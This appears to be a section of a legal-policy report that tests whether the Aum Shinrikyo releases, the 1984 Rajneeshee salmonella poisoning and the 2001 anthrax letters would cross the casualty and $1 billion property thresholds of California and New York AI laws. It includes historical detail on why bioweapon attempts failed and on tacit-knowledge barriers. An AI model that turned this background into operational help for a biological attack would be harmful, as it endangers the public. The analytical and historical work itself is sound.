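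Nobody looked for anthrax cases in Kameido at the time because nobody knew there was a reason to. Takahashi and colleagues searched for past cases in 1999. They used the addresses of the 118 people who had complained to identify the area at highest risk, which had about 7,000 residents, and telephoned doctors at 39 medical facilities serving it. None recalled a case of anthrax, an unexplained serious respiratory illness or the type of meningitis that anthrax can cause. Doctors in Japan must also report anthrax to the government, and they reported only four human cases nationwide in the 1990s. One was a man in his eighties from the neighboring ward, but he fell ill more than a year after the release and had no apparent connection with it.

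The survey asked doctors to remember patients from six years earlier and could not cover people who had only been passing through, so it could have missed a mild case, or a single severe one in somebody with a weak immune system. But 51 deaths or serious illnesses in the high-risk area would have meant about one resident in 137, and it is very unlikely that 39 medical facilities missed or forgot an outbreak of that size.

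The laboratory result supports the same conclusion and does not depend on anyone's memory. If a second, dangerous strain had made up 6 percent of the anthrax bacteria in the tube, the chance that 48 colonies picked at random would all belong to the vaccine strain would be 0.94⁴⁸, or about 5 percent. However, the tube came from only one release, so it cannot establish what Aum later spread from the truck.

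The evidence that the botulinum attempts harmed no one is thinner, since there was no comparable survey or surviving sample. The main reason to think they were harmless is that members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) recounts that one member fell into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of the disease. Olson warns that casualties from some of the releases may have gone undetected, or that doctors may have attributed them to other causes. That could have happened with a few people, but botulism can paralyze the muscles used for breathing, and dozens of such patients arriving at Tokyo's hospitals would have been hard to overlook.

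The nausea in Kameido matters only under the any-illness test. If all 118 people who complained on July 1 had been ill, the release would pass that test with more than twice the number required. But they complained about a smell, only some of them reported symptoms, and no doctor is known to have confirmed any. The symptoms were also brief and not typical of anthrax. Even if they counted as illnesses, they could hardly be called serious injuries, so the release fails any plausible reading of the statute.

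The attack also fails the property test. Neighbors reported stained cars and sidewalks and the deaths of some birds and pets. Pets are legally property, but nothing suggests that the total damage came near $1 billion.

### Intent, capability and outcome

A casualty count gives the Kameido release the same score as a hoax, although one was an attempt at mass murder and the other would be a prank. The difference lies in intent, which the tests do not measure. For a group like Aum, the chance of crossing the threshold is the product of three probabilities:

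P(more than 50 casualties) = P(attempt) × P(working weapon, given an attempt) × P(more than 50 casualties, given a working weapon)

Aum tried repeatedly, so the first probability was 1. The second was apparently close to zero for biological weapons. Since the group almost certainly never had a working biological weapon, its record provides almost no evidence about the third.

That second probability is surprising given what Aum had. Bleek notes that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and had built substantial facilities for them. The head of the biological program had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. Danzig's team estimated that the group's botulinum effort produced about 450 metric tons of liquid, which apparently contained little or no effective toxin. Anyone who judged the risk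 by money, staff, time or output alone would have greatly overrated Aum's biological program, though they would have been right to worry about its chemical one.

### Bad management or a deeper barrier

Danzig attributes the failure partly to a lack of practical skill. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said when the report came out, but Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained with viruses. Chemistry relied less on such a feel, so Aum's trained members could make more progress there by following written instructions. The group was also badly organized for research. Its leaders ran the weapons projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he made decisions without hearing about bad results. Police pressure was "remarkably lax", but it still frightened the group into shelving its programs several times.

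Most of these faults came from how Aum worked rather than from the difficulty of biological weapons. Bleek concludes that the failures owed as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum also kept going after each failure, which gave it more chances to learn. But Bleek also argues that if the group had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. Better management might therefore have removed some obstacles without bringing Aum close to success.

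In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) emphasizes tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and by working beside someone who already has it. On this account, access to materials and scientific papers is a poor guide to what a group can do. Secrecy makes this skill harder to share because members of a covert program cannot freely consult outsiders or even one another. She finds the same constraints in Aum as in much larger state programs. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she does not think AI removes the barrier.

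Her evidence comes mainly from comparing Aum with government programs. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her later book on the subject, Philip Egert points out that the American and Soviet programs also fell short of their aims, despite resources that no terrorist group could match. Since governments struggled for decades, Aum's failure is unsurprising. Egert adds that Aum lost some of its practical knowledge when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

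Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, finds in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that Aum never obtained a dangerous strain and apparently could not work successfully with the strains it had. Al-Qaeda, which made the other most serious attempt, seems not to have begun laboratory work before American forces occupied Afghanistan. Leitenberg (2009) describes international terrorist groups as having little or no scientific competence and no known access to dangerous strains or laboratories. He has also accused those who warned of imminent bioterrorism of deliberate exaggeration, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006), a Washington think tank, welcomed his work as an antidote. After his followers' repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

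The case for a deep barrier has two gaps. First, it applies only to outsiders. The University of Maryland's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* attributes the anthrax letters of 2001 to a highly trained researcher at a leading American biodefense laboratory, and such a researcher already has the tacit knowledge Aum lacked. Second, Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admires Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, objects in the same roundtable that she never defines success. A government may reject a weapon as useless on the battlefield even though it could kill a great many civilians, so the poor results of state programs do not prove that mass killing is equally hard. Hymans also asks how the Soviet program achieved anything if its management was as bad as she describes. She answers that the country had a long history of research in the relevant sciences, which suggests that knowledge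 mattered more than organization.

### Whether Aum was merely unlucky

Some of the same writers give chance a larger role. Danzig compared the threat from cults to Russian roulette, in which one bizarre and fruitless idea follows another until "one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". Hymans argues that only luck prevented tens of thousands of deaths when a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

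Sverdlovsk is a poor guide to Aum, however, because the Soviet Union had a working weapon and Aum did not. Luck can decide whether a dangerous release kills ten people or ten thousand, but it could not make a livestock vaccine deadly. Repeated attempts did not improve Aum's chances much either, because they shared the same staff and many of the same faults, and so were not independent. Takahashi and colleagues say that the absence of cases at Kameido "has not been fully explained", but they too suspect that several causes contributed. More than one thing would probably have had to go differently for Aum's attacks to succeed.

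Danzig's comparison to Russian roulette fits attempts across different groups and weapons better than it fits Aum's biological program alone. The weapon that worked for Aum was sarin, a chemical agent. There have also been too few serious biological attempts to show how often a determined group would succeed. If groups like Aum and al-Qaeda each had an independent one-in-three chance of success, both would still fail (2/3)², or 44 percent, of the time.

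## The Rajneeshee salmonella poisoning, 1984

Six years before Aum Shinrikyo's first biological attempt, members of another religious movement, the Rajneeshees, made at least 751 people ill in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500. They used salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. Nobody died, and hospitals admitted about 45 patients, six fewer than the hospital test requires. Whether the attack crosses the fifty-person threshold therefore depends on how severe an illness must be to count as a "serious injury".

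### The plot to win a county election

Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh and his followers moved from India to a large Oregon ranch in 1981 and built a town there, Rajneeshpuram, which soon had about 2,500 permanent residents. They quarreled with their neighbors over land use and took control of the nearby town of Antelope by moving in enough voters to win its council election. They then turned to Wasco County, whose three commissioners ruled on many of the permits the commune needed. Two commissioners hostile to the group faced reelection in November 1984.

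Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, ran the commune and led the plot. The group brought in more than 3,500 homeless people from across the country to register as voters and planned to make local residents too sick to vote. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp estimate in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025) that even with the newcomers, the group would have had about 5,500 votes against 14,000. To win, it would have had to keep more than 8,500 opponents at home, over eleven times the number who fell ill. According to a former member, Sheela quoted Rajneesh as saying that it was best not to hurt people, but not to worry if a few died.

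On August 29 members poisoned the two hostile commissioners during a visit to the ranch. Both fell ill, and one, William Hulse, spent four days in a hospital and reportedly nearly died. In September members contaminated food in ten restaurants in The Dalles, mainly at salad bars, as a trial run for election day. The county clerk, Sue Proffitt, was among those who fell ill, according to The Daily Herald's *Bioterror attack haunts town*. On October 10 she halted voter registration, which stopped most of the newcomers from voting. The group had already given up on the election and carried out no further mass poisonings.

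Probably no more than a dozen leaders knew of the poisonings or took part, according to Oxford University Press (2009). Sheela pleaded guilty in 1986 and served about three years in prison. The criminal cases against members of the group, which also involved murder plots, did not end until 2005.

### Counting the sick

The standard figures come from *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, published in 1997 by Török, Tauxe and other epidemiologists who had investigated the outbreak. They counted 751 people with salmonella illness who had eaten or worked at restaurants in the area, identifying cases by either symptoms or a laboratory test. The first wave of the outbreak ran from September 9 to 18 and the second from September 19 to October 10. Turner and colleagues attribute at least 88 cases to the first wave and at least 586 to the second, leaving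 77 unassigned.

Jim Weaver, an Oregon congressman, gave different figures in a speech to the House of Representatives five months after the outbreak (Weaver, 1985, *The town that was poisoned*). He reported 715 confirmed cases, another 117 people with "severe symptoms", and over 45 people in hospitals. The 117 apparently had no laboratory confirmation of their illness. If their symptoms counted as serious injuries, they alone would cross the threshold. But Weaver was a politician summarizing early reports, and he did not explain what he meant by "severe". Turner and colleagues use the word even more loosely when they write that all 751 patients had severe gastrointestinal poisoning.

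The true number of cases was probably higher than 751, because health officials learned of most patients through routine reports from doctors and laboratories rather than by searching for them. The Dalles is on an interstate highway, and salmonella usually takes several hours to a few days to cause symptoms, so a traveler could have eaten there and fallen ill in another state. Some travelers may have been hospitalized far from Oregon, where nobody would have connected them with the outbreak. Six such patients would raise the number hospitalized from 45 to 51.

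| Test | Total | Result at the fifty-person threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths-only | 0 | Fails |
| Severe-injury | Unknown, at least 2 | Probably fails |
| Hospital | About 45 | Fails by six |
| Any-illness | 751 | Passes |
| Property | No reliable estimate | Almost certainly fails |

The two known severe cases are a pregnant woman and her baby, who was born in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Turner and colleagues report that both barely survived. Hulse would be a third, but Rajneeshees poisoned him separately, before the restaurant attacks. Adding him to the hospital total gives 46, which is still below fifty.

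The restaurants lost customers, and the authorities closed every salad bar in town on September 25, but no reliable estimate of the cost seems to exist. The ten restaurants would have had to lose an average of $100 million each to reach $1 billion. Most of their losses were also from lost trade, not property damage. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) distinguishes the two in its rules for product tampering, which list "substantial property damage or monetary loss" among the reasons for a longer sentence. Only the discarded food, and perhaps some equipment, would clearly count as property under the AI laws.

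### When an illness is a serious injury

The AI laws do not define "serious injury", but criminal law defines similar phrases. Sheela pleaded guilty to the restaurant poisonings under a 1983 federal law against tampering with food, medicine and other consumer products. That law, the U.S. Code's *Tampering with consumer products* section, defines "bodily injury" to include any illness, so all 751 patients had a bodily injury under it. This supports the view that a disease can be an injury under the AI laws too.

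A "serious" bodily injury under the same section must involve at least one of the following:

- a substantial risk of death;
- extreme physical pain;
- protracted and obvious disfigurement;
- protracted loss or impairment of the function of a body part, organ or mental faculty.

The Ninth Circuit's *Assault Resulting in Serious Bodily Injury*, a model jury instruction for federal assault trials, has essentially the same list. Most people recover from salmonella without treatment, so few of the 751 patients would qualify through a risk of death or lasting impairment. They are more likely to qualify through extreme pain, because salmonella often causes severe abdominal cramps. If a court accepted the cramps of 51 patients, or 6.8 percent of the total, as extreme pain, the attack would cross the threshold without any deaths.

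California's Penal Code defines "serious bodily injury" as "a serious impairment of physical condition" and gives examples such as loss of consciousness, concussion and a broken bone. It defines "great bodily injury" as "a significant or substantial physical injury", which the standard jury instructions explain as more than minor or moderate harm. Neither definition requires the harm to last, so a California court could count a patient who was badly dehydrated for three days and then recovered fully. A federal court would also need to find extreme pain or a substantial risk of death.

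Even these two California phrases do not always lead to the same verdict. In *In re Cabrera*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2023, a single punch had knocked a man unconscious for several minutes, and he needed three stitches. The jury found a serious bodily injury but could not agree on whether it was also a great one. The trial judge decided that it was and added five years to the attacker's sentence. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional, because a finding of serious injury does not automatically establish great injury and the question belonged to the jury. Justice Goodwin Liu, writing for the court, noted that it had repeatedly declined to rule that any particular type of injury always qualifies.

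If a brief loss of consciousness is a serious injury, several days in a hospital with a bacterial infection could easily be one as well. But the hospital patients alone are not enough. Let *a* be the share of the 45 hospital patients who were seriously injured and *b* the share of the other 706 people who fell ill. The attack crosses the threshold if

45*a* + 706*b* ≥ 51

If every hospital patient counts, only six of the others (less than 1 percent) need to count as well. If only half of the hospital patients count, about 4 percent of the others must count. Both figures are plausible under a broad definition, because many people with painful or debilitating food poisoning stay at home. Under a definition that required danger to life or lasting harm, *a* and *b* would probably both be far too small to reach the threshold.

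The criminal definitions are only a guide, since the AI laws do not adopt any of them. Courts also tend to resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, while California's AI law calls for a liberal reading. If judges in each state followed their own criminal law, the same 751 illnesses could amount to a catastrophe in California but not in New York, although the two AI laws use the same words. New York's Penal Law defines "serious physical injury" by a substantial risk of death or by serious and lasting harm, and does not mention pain.

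### Ten restaurants over several weeks

The attack fails both the deaths-only and hospital tests even when all ten restaurants count as one incident, so grouping the poisonings differently does not change either result. The grouping matters only if "serious injury" includes many people who were never admitted to a hospital. In that case, a smaller incident would need a larger share of its victims to be seriously injured to reach 51.

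| What counts as the incident | People ill | Share who would need a serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| All ten restaurants | 751 | 6.8 percent |
| The second wave | At least 586 | 8.7 percent |
| The first wave | At least 88 | 58 percent |
| An average restaurant | About 75 | 68 percent |

Treating the two waves as separate incidents makes little difference, because most of the known cases were in the second. Treating each restaurant separately would almost certainly put the attack below the threshold, since it is hard to believe that two-thirds of the people with food poisoning at any one restaurant were seriously injured.

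The case for treating the poisonings as a single incident is weaker than for the Tokyo subway attack, where five attackers struck at almost the same moment. The Rajneeshee members went out on different days and could have stopped after the first wave. START, the University of Maryland consortium that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, records attacks as separate incidents if they are separated in either time or place. Under that rule, the restaurant poisonings would count as at least ten incidents. However, the rule is meant to help researchers count attacks consistently, not to measure how much harm a plan did.

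The same people carried out the restaurant poisonings with the same bacterium, in one town and for one purpose. Doctors and health officials also handled the illnesses as a single outbreak. A court asking what a developer's model had helped to cause would probably find those links more important than the dates. The August poisoning of the commissioners is harder to group with the others because it targeted particular people and took place at the ranch, although it was part of the same campaign to control the county.

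Criminal law largely avoids this problem by counting victims. In tampering cases, the U.S. Sentencing Commission tells judges to treat a single count that involves several seriously injured people as if there were a separate count for each. A sentence can therefore reflect 10 victims or 50 without anyone deciding how many incidents there were. The AI laws have a single cutoff, so applying them requires that decision.

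### Whether a food-poisoning bacterium is a biological weapon

The attack would fall outside the weapons route if salmonella were not a biological weapon. The AI laws do not require a terrorist motive, so a poisoning meant to win a county election can still involve a weapon. That answers a related doubt in an Oxford University Press publication, that the attack was arguably less an act of bioterrorism than a simple criminal attempt to manipulate an election.

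International law defines biological weapons mainly by purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans microbial agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't list specific agents or set a minimum death rate. A food-safety laboratory may keep salmonella for testing, but the same bacteria become a prohibited weapon when someone keeps them to poison voters. The treaty binds governments, not individuals, so each country needs its own law to punish private attackers.

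Congress did not enact such a law until 1990, which is one reason federal prosecutors used the tampering law. The 1990 statute defines a biological agent as any microorganism capable of causing death, disease or other biological malfunction in a living thing, and makes it a crime to possess one for use as a weapon. Salmonella plainly fits that definition. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also classes it as a Category B potential biological weapon, below agents such as anthrax that spread more easily or kill more often. Even a definition limited to agents with a military history might include it, because Turner and colleagues describe German, French and Japanese military programs that studied or used salmonella species.

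Courts do not always apply so broad a definition in full. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the federal chemical weapons law to a woman who had tried to injure her husband's lover and caused a minor burn. The Court reasoned that nobody would ordinarily call such a crime the use of a chemical weapon. But most people would probably accept that an organized attack that made 751 people ill involved a biological weapon. A narrow definition is also less necessary in the AI laws, because the casualty threshold already excludes minor poisonings. If "biological weapon" covered only highly lethal agents, the laws would screen for severity twice and could exclude an attack that had seriously injured hundreds of people.

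### A year before anyone recognized the attack

The county health department began receiving reports of illness on September 17, according to the CDC's *Forensic Epidemiology Case Study III*, a training exercise based on the outbreak. Investigators soon suspected the salad bars. Török and colleagues found that eight of the ten affected restaurants had salad bars, compared with three of the other 28 in town. But they found no food, supplier or water source common to all ten, and the contaminated items differed between restaurants.

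In November investigators concluded that improper food handling was to blame. Restaurant workers had also fallen ill and may have contaminated food, and poor refrigeration may have helped the bacteria grow. Nobody had claimed responsibility or made demands. But improper handling did not explain why takeout customers and guests at private banquets in the same restaurants did not get sick, although the same staff had prepared their food.

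Sabotage was also extremely rare, and ordinary outbreaks were common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one restaurant outbreak in 10,000 is deliberate and that the odd pattern in The Dalles was 100 times as likely under sabotage as under an accident. The probability of sabotage would still be only about 1 percent. Investigators could therefore notice strong evidence of an attack and still reasonably think an accident more likely.

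In his speech of February 28, 1985, Weaver argued that the contamination must have been deliberate, pointed to the commune and called for a criminal investigation. Critics accused him of paranoia and prejudice. He later told the History News Network that the state's health authorities "did not want to face the truth" because they were afraid of causing panic. He was right about the attack, but his account of the authorities' motives is a guess, and the rarity of sabotage is enough to explain their mistake.

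The proof came only when the commune fell apart. Sheela and several associates left in September 1985, and former members began talking to the police. In October, about 13 months after the first cases, investigators searched a laboratory at Rajneeshpuram and found salmonella that Török and colleagues could not distinguish from the strain that had made people ill. The Kameido release was discovered in much the same way.

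A group that stays together and keeps quiet may therefore never appear in the record of biological attacks, especially if it uses a common bacterium. That makes the record a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks happen, and it limits any rule that takes effect only once somebody recognizes an attack. California's AI law requires developers to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. If a model had helped the Rajneeshees, its developer might have had nothing to report for a year, because the outbreak in The Dalles was officially food poisoning. The duty to assess catastrophic risk in advance does not depend on anyone noticing an attack.

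## The anthrax letters, 2001

The Rajneeshee poisoning made hundreds of people ill but did little damage to property. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused 22 known infections and five deaths, too few for any of the casualty tests, but they contaminated government offices, newsrooms and postal centers, some of which stayed closed for years. The cleanup cost about $320 million, and an FBI document put the total damage above $1 billion. Whether the letters cross the property threshold depends on which costs count as damage to, or loss of, property.

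### The two mailings

Investigators recovered four letters containing anthrax spores, all mailed in or near Trenton, New Jersey. Two, postmarked September 18, went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. The other two, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) allows for a fifth letter, to American Media, a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, where two employees caught anthrax but nobody found a letter.

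The first nine patients fell ill between September 22 and October 1, before any doctor had identified the disease. On October 4 officials announced that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, had inhaled anthrax. He died the next day. Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, called the case "isolated", according to the National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005). At least seven people in the Northeast already had undiagnosed skin anthrax.

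On October 15 one of Daschle's aides opened the letter to the senator. Investigators found the Leahy letter a month later, still unopened, in impounded mail.

Postal workers were among the worst affected, although officials had first worried about people who opened mail because they assumed that spores could not escape from a sealed envelope. Four employees of the Brentwood mail center in Washington developed inhalational anthrax, and two of them, Thomas Morris Jr. and Joseph Curseen Jr., died. The four had worked different shifts in different parts of the building, and *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (Dewan, Fry and colleagues, 2002) reports contamination throughout it. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) reports six cases in New Jersey, including four employees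 of the Trenton mail center. All six patients survived.

A 61-year-old hospital stockroom worker in New York and a 94-year-old retiree in Connecticut also died, though neither woman had a known link to the targets or the postal service. Investigators found no spores in either woman's home and suspect that both received ordinary mail that had picked up spores in transit. Such infections must have been very rare, because the affected centers in New Jersey and Washington handled 85 million pieces of mail after the October letters, and a search of hospitals serving 10.5 million people nearby found no further cases.

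### Twenty-two cases, or perhaps 23

The standard count comes from the CDC's investigation. Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues (2002), in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, identified 22 patients in seven states. Eleven had inhaled spores, and five of them died. The other 11 had skin anthrax, which causes sores and is rarely fatal with treatment, and all survived. Four of the skin cases were "suspected" rather than confirmed, because only one laboratory test supported each diagnosis.

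The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Anthrax Letters* gives 23 cases and cites the CDC as its source. The extra case may be a laboratory worker who caught skin anthrax in March 2002 while processing samples for the investigation. But the Council's breakdown includes no laboratory worker and appears to have one more postal worker than the CDC's list, so the extra case may be a mistake. The difference does not affect any of the tests.

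| Test | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths-only | 5 | Fails |
| Severe-injury | Between 11 and 22 | Fails |
| Hospital | At most 22 | Fails |
| Any-illness | 22 | Fails |
| Property | About $320 million for cleanup, over $1 billion on the FBI's figure | Probably fails |

The figure for the severe-injury test is a range because it is unclear how many of the skin infections qualify. Inhaled anthrax is life-threatening, so all 11 patients who had it count. Some of the skin infections were serious too, since five of the six New Jersey patients went to a hospital and only two of the six had inhaled anthrax.

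Jernigan and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have missed some cases by treating skin anthrax as an infected spider bite without testing for it. But doctors would have had to miss 29 cases, more than the 22 they found, for the total to reach 51. In 2004 two doctors, Tyler Cymet and Gary Kerkvliet, proposed raising the number of people harmed to 68. They had treated a postal inspector who became severely ill after working at Brentwood, but whose blood tests showed neither anthrax bacteria nor antibodies. A total of 68 would pass the any-illness test if that test accepted unconfirmed cases, but it would not show that more than 50 people were seriously injured.

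Counting people who were exposed but stayed healthy would also bring the total close to the threshold. After Daschle's aide opened the letter, nasal swabs detected spores in 28 people, none of whom fell ill. Adding them to the 22 patients gives 50, one short of the number required. The National Research Council counts 31 people who tested positive for exposure, which would bring the total to 53. But it would be a stretch to call a spore in the nose an injury, let alone a serious one.

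### How antibiotics held the count down

People who inhale anthrax spores can often avoid the disease by taking antibiotics before symptoms begin. The treatment has to last for weeks because spores can lie dormant in the lungs. About 32,000 people started preventive antibiotics in the fall of 2001, and health officials recommended a 60-day course for about 10,300 of them.

Jernigan and colleagues report no further cases at the sites where exposed people started treatment. They conclude that antibiotics "almost certainly averted" disease among Senate staff and probably prevented more cases among postal workers. Senate staff were treated sooner because the letter identified the powder as anthrax, and they began treatment the same day. Brentwood stayed open for another six days, and all four of its infected workers were ill by the time it closed. About 78 percent of its employees later received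 antibiotics.

The treatment would not have had to save many people to change the result. The attack fell 29 casualties short of the fifty-person threshold, and 29 is only about one in 355 of the people advised to complete the full course:

29 / 10,300 ≈ 0.28 percent

If antibiotics prevented at least 29 serious illnesses, the attack would have crossed the threshold without them. Greene and colleagues found that 1.2 percent of the 170 employees present at the Trenton center when the October letters passed through became ill, about four times the rate that 29 cases among the 10,300 would represent. Most of the 10,300 were probably less exposed than those employees, so the 1.2 percent rate would not apply to all of them, but it makes 29 prevented cases plausible.

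Antibiotics cannot fully explain why more people did not fall ill, because many did not take them. Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002) surveyed 100 workers at a contaminated mail center for *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*. Only 68 had started treatment, and 21 of those had stopped within three weeks. Some doubted that they had been exposed. No further cases occurred at the center, which suggests that most of its workers had never been in much danger. It is therefore uncertain how many illnesses antibiotics prevented nationwide.

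The number of casualties depends on the medical response as well as the attack. If two attacks exposed the same number of people to the same danger, only the one with the slower response might count as a catastrophe. Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997), in *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, concluded from a model of airborne attacks that rapid preventive treatment was the most important way to reduce losses. A developer's estimate of future casualties therefore depends partly on how quickly doctors would recognize the disease and how many people they could treat. The AI laws do not specify how good a response the developer should assume.

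The tests can also leave out the cost of a successful response. *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Zacchia and Schmitt, 2018) estimates that medical care cost about $177 million. The largest share went to people who sought preventive treatment without any sign that they had been exposed. Preventive spending lowers the casualty count, but it does not count toward the $1 billion threshold because it is not property damage.

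### What the cost estimates include

In 2012 the same two researchers estimated that decontamination cost about $320 million, including testing buildings for spores and moving workers elsewhere, according to CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2012). *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy*, a later paper, cites their work for a figure of more than $290 million for decontamination alone.

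Figures for individual buildings support an estimate of that size. The National Research Council's 2005 report gives about $27 million for Capitol Hill, $200 million for the Brentwood and Trenton postal centers together, $10 million for the State Department and less than $5 million for American Media. These total about $242 million. The Council thought the postal figure was probably too low, and its list omits the cost of cleaning NBC's offices. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) gives a somewhat higher figure of $41.7 million for government buildings in Washington, but the difference is too small to matter here.

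The figure of more than $1 billion comes from an FBI document that Allan Lengel of The Washington Post described in 2005. His article, *FBI probe of 2001 anthrax attacks yields no arrests; trail going cold*, reports that the document put the damage above $1 billion "including cleanup costs", but gives no breakdown. Government Executive later reported $1 billion as the FBI's estimate for cleanup, although Lengel had described a total that only included cleanup. If the later version were right, Schmitt and Zacchia would have missed about $680 million in cleanup costs, more than twice what they found.

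The FBI's figure may also include spending on prevention. In a 2004 estimate quoted by the National Research Council, Chapman and Leng put spending to "test for, remediate, and prevent" contamination at almost $1 billion. The two figures are similar in size, which suggests that they cover similar costs, but this is only a guess.

The Postal Service forecast much larger losses. Early in 2002 it expected to spend about $60 million on medical treatment, testing and cleanup, and another $1.2 billion that fiscal year on protecting workers and starting to evaluate protection for people who receive mail, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). It also expected to lose $2 billion in revenue because people were sending less mail. The treatment and cleanup forecast was far too low, since Brentwood alone eventually cost $130 million to clean. In late 2001 Fox News reported estimates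 of damage and lost revenue ranging from $3 billion to $7 billion or more.

### Which costs are damage to property

Cleanup has the strongest case for counting as property damage. Owners could not safely use the contaminated areas until someone had cleaned them, and in some places the physical destruction was obvious. An NBC manager described the network's approach to contaminated areas as "when in doubt we gutted". A developer's lawyer could still object that spores do not break anything and that most of the buildings went back into use.

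The cost of closing a building is harder to classify. Brentwood stayed closed for about two years, and American Media's staff moved out for good. "Loss of property" could mean only permanent loss, or it could include temporary loss of use. A court that took the wider reading might add the rental value of the closed buildings to the cost of cleaning them. No published estimate of that value seems to exist, but it would have to be about $680 million to bring the total to $1 billion, far more than it cost to clean every building. The $320 million already includes some of the cost of relocating workers.

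Lost mail revenue is a weaker candidate for property damage because the Postal Service never owned the money customers would have spent on letters they decided not to send. The California Legislature's removal of "rights in money" from the definition also counts against including it. The best argument for including it is that the act covers intangible property, and a business's relationship with its customers can be an intangible asset. The exclusion for lost equity supports this argument, because the Legislature would not have needed it if a fall in value could never count as property damage. But customers who mail less for a few months have not necessarily ended the relationship, so this argument would probably not cover all the missing revenue.

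It is also hard to say how much of the lost revenue the anthrax letters caused. The Postal Service had expected to lose $1.35 billion that year before the attacks, according to PBS (2001), and the September 11 attacks had disrupted the economy a week before the first anthrax mailing. But a court would only need to add about a third of the $2 billion to the cost of cleanup to reach $1 billion.

Protective spending should not count as property damage, because it pays for safety in a future attack instead of repairing damage from the last one. According to the U.S. Postal Service, federal emergency-preparedness funding for the mail eventually reached $1.265 billion. Some of it bought equipment that the service then owned, so it would be odd to treat that money as a loss of property. If all later security spending counted, including the additional $5.6 billion that Congress approved for vaccines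 and drugs in 2004, a government could also turn almost any frightening attack into a $1 billion catastrophe by spending enough in response.

| Costs counted | Total | Result at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Decontamination, testing and relocation | $320 million | Fails |
| The same, plus medical spending | $497 million | Fails |
| Testing, cleanup and prevention, as Chapman and Leng estimate | Almost $1 billion | Narrowly fails |
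| The FBI's total | More than $1 billion | Passes if all of it counts |
| Decontamination, testing and relocation, plus the Postal Service's protective measures for 2002 | $1.52 billion | Passes |
| Decontamination, testing and relocation, plus forecast lost revenue | $2.32 billion | Passes |

The narrower totals would stay below the monetary threshold even after adjustment for inflation. Consumer prices in the United States have less than doubled since 2001, so decontamination, testing and relocation would still cost less than $640 million in today's dollars, or less than $994 million with medical spending included. Chapman and Leng's figure would easily pass the threshold after adjustment, but it includes the cost of prevention.

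The anthrax letters therefore probably fail the property test. The known costs pass only if they include lost revenue or protective spending, neither of which fits the wording of the AI laws well. A breakdown of the FBI's figure could change that conclusion if it showed more than $1 billion in cleanup and physical damage, but the records for individual buildings make that unlikely.

### Two mailings three weeks apart

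The two mailings were 21 days apart. Jernigan and colleagues linked 11 of the 22 cases to the September letters and eight to the October letters, and could not link the other three to either. Treating the mailings as separate incidents cannot change the result of any casualty test, because even all 22 cases fall short of 51.

If the FBI's total was only slightly above $1 billion, separating the costs of the September letters, which contaminated NBC's offices, could leave the October mailing below the property threshold. But any division would be partly arbitrary, because both sets of letters passed through the Trenton center and nobody could say how much of the cleanup there was due to each.

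A court could reasonably treat the mailings as one incident or two. The evidence that they had the same sender favors one. The letters came from the same area in the same type of envelope and had similar messages, and laboratory tests could not distinguish the bacteria. The main argument for two is that the sender had time to reconsider. The news had reported Stevens's death by October 9, so the sender mailed the second set knowing that anthrax had killed someone. That makes the October mailing look more like a new decision than the second step of an attack already under way.

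### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI investigated for several years before focusing on Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Earlier, officials had publicly named another scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a person of interest. Hatfill denied involvement, sued the government and received a $5.8 million settlement. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that he had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

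No court ever tested that conclusion. The FBI had asked the National Academies to review the science in its investigation, and the National Research Council's committee reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. This finding weakened what had seemed the strongest part of the case. It did not contradict the Justice Department's conclusion, because the committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty and the department had also relied on other evidence, including his behavior and statements. Several of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he was responsible. Leahy told the FBI's director in 2008 that he believed other people were involved, while Daschle thought Ivins had acted alone.

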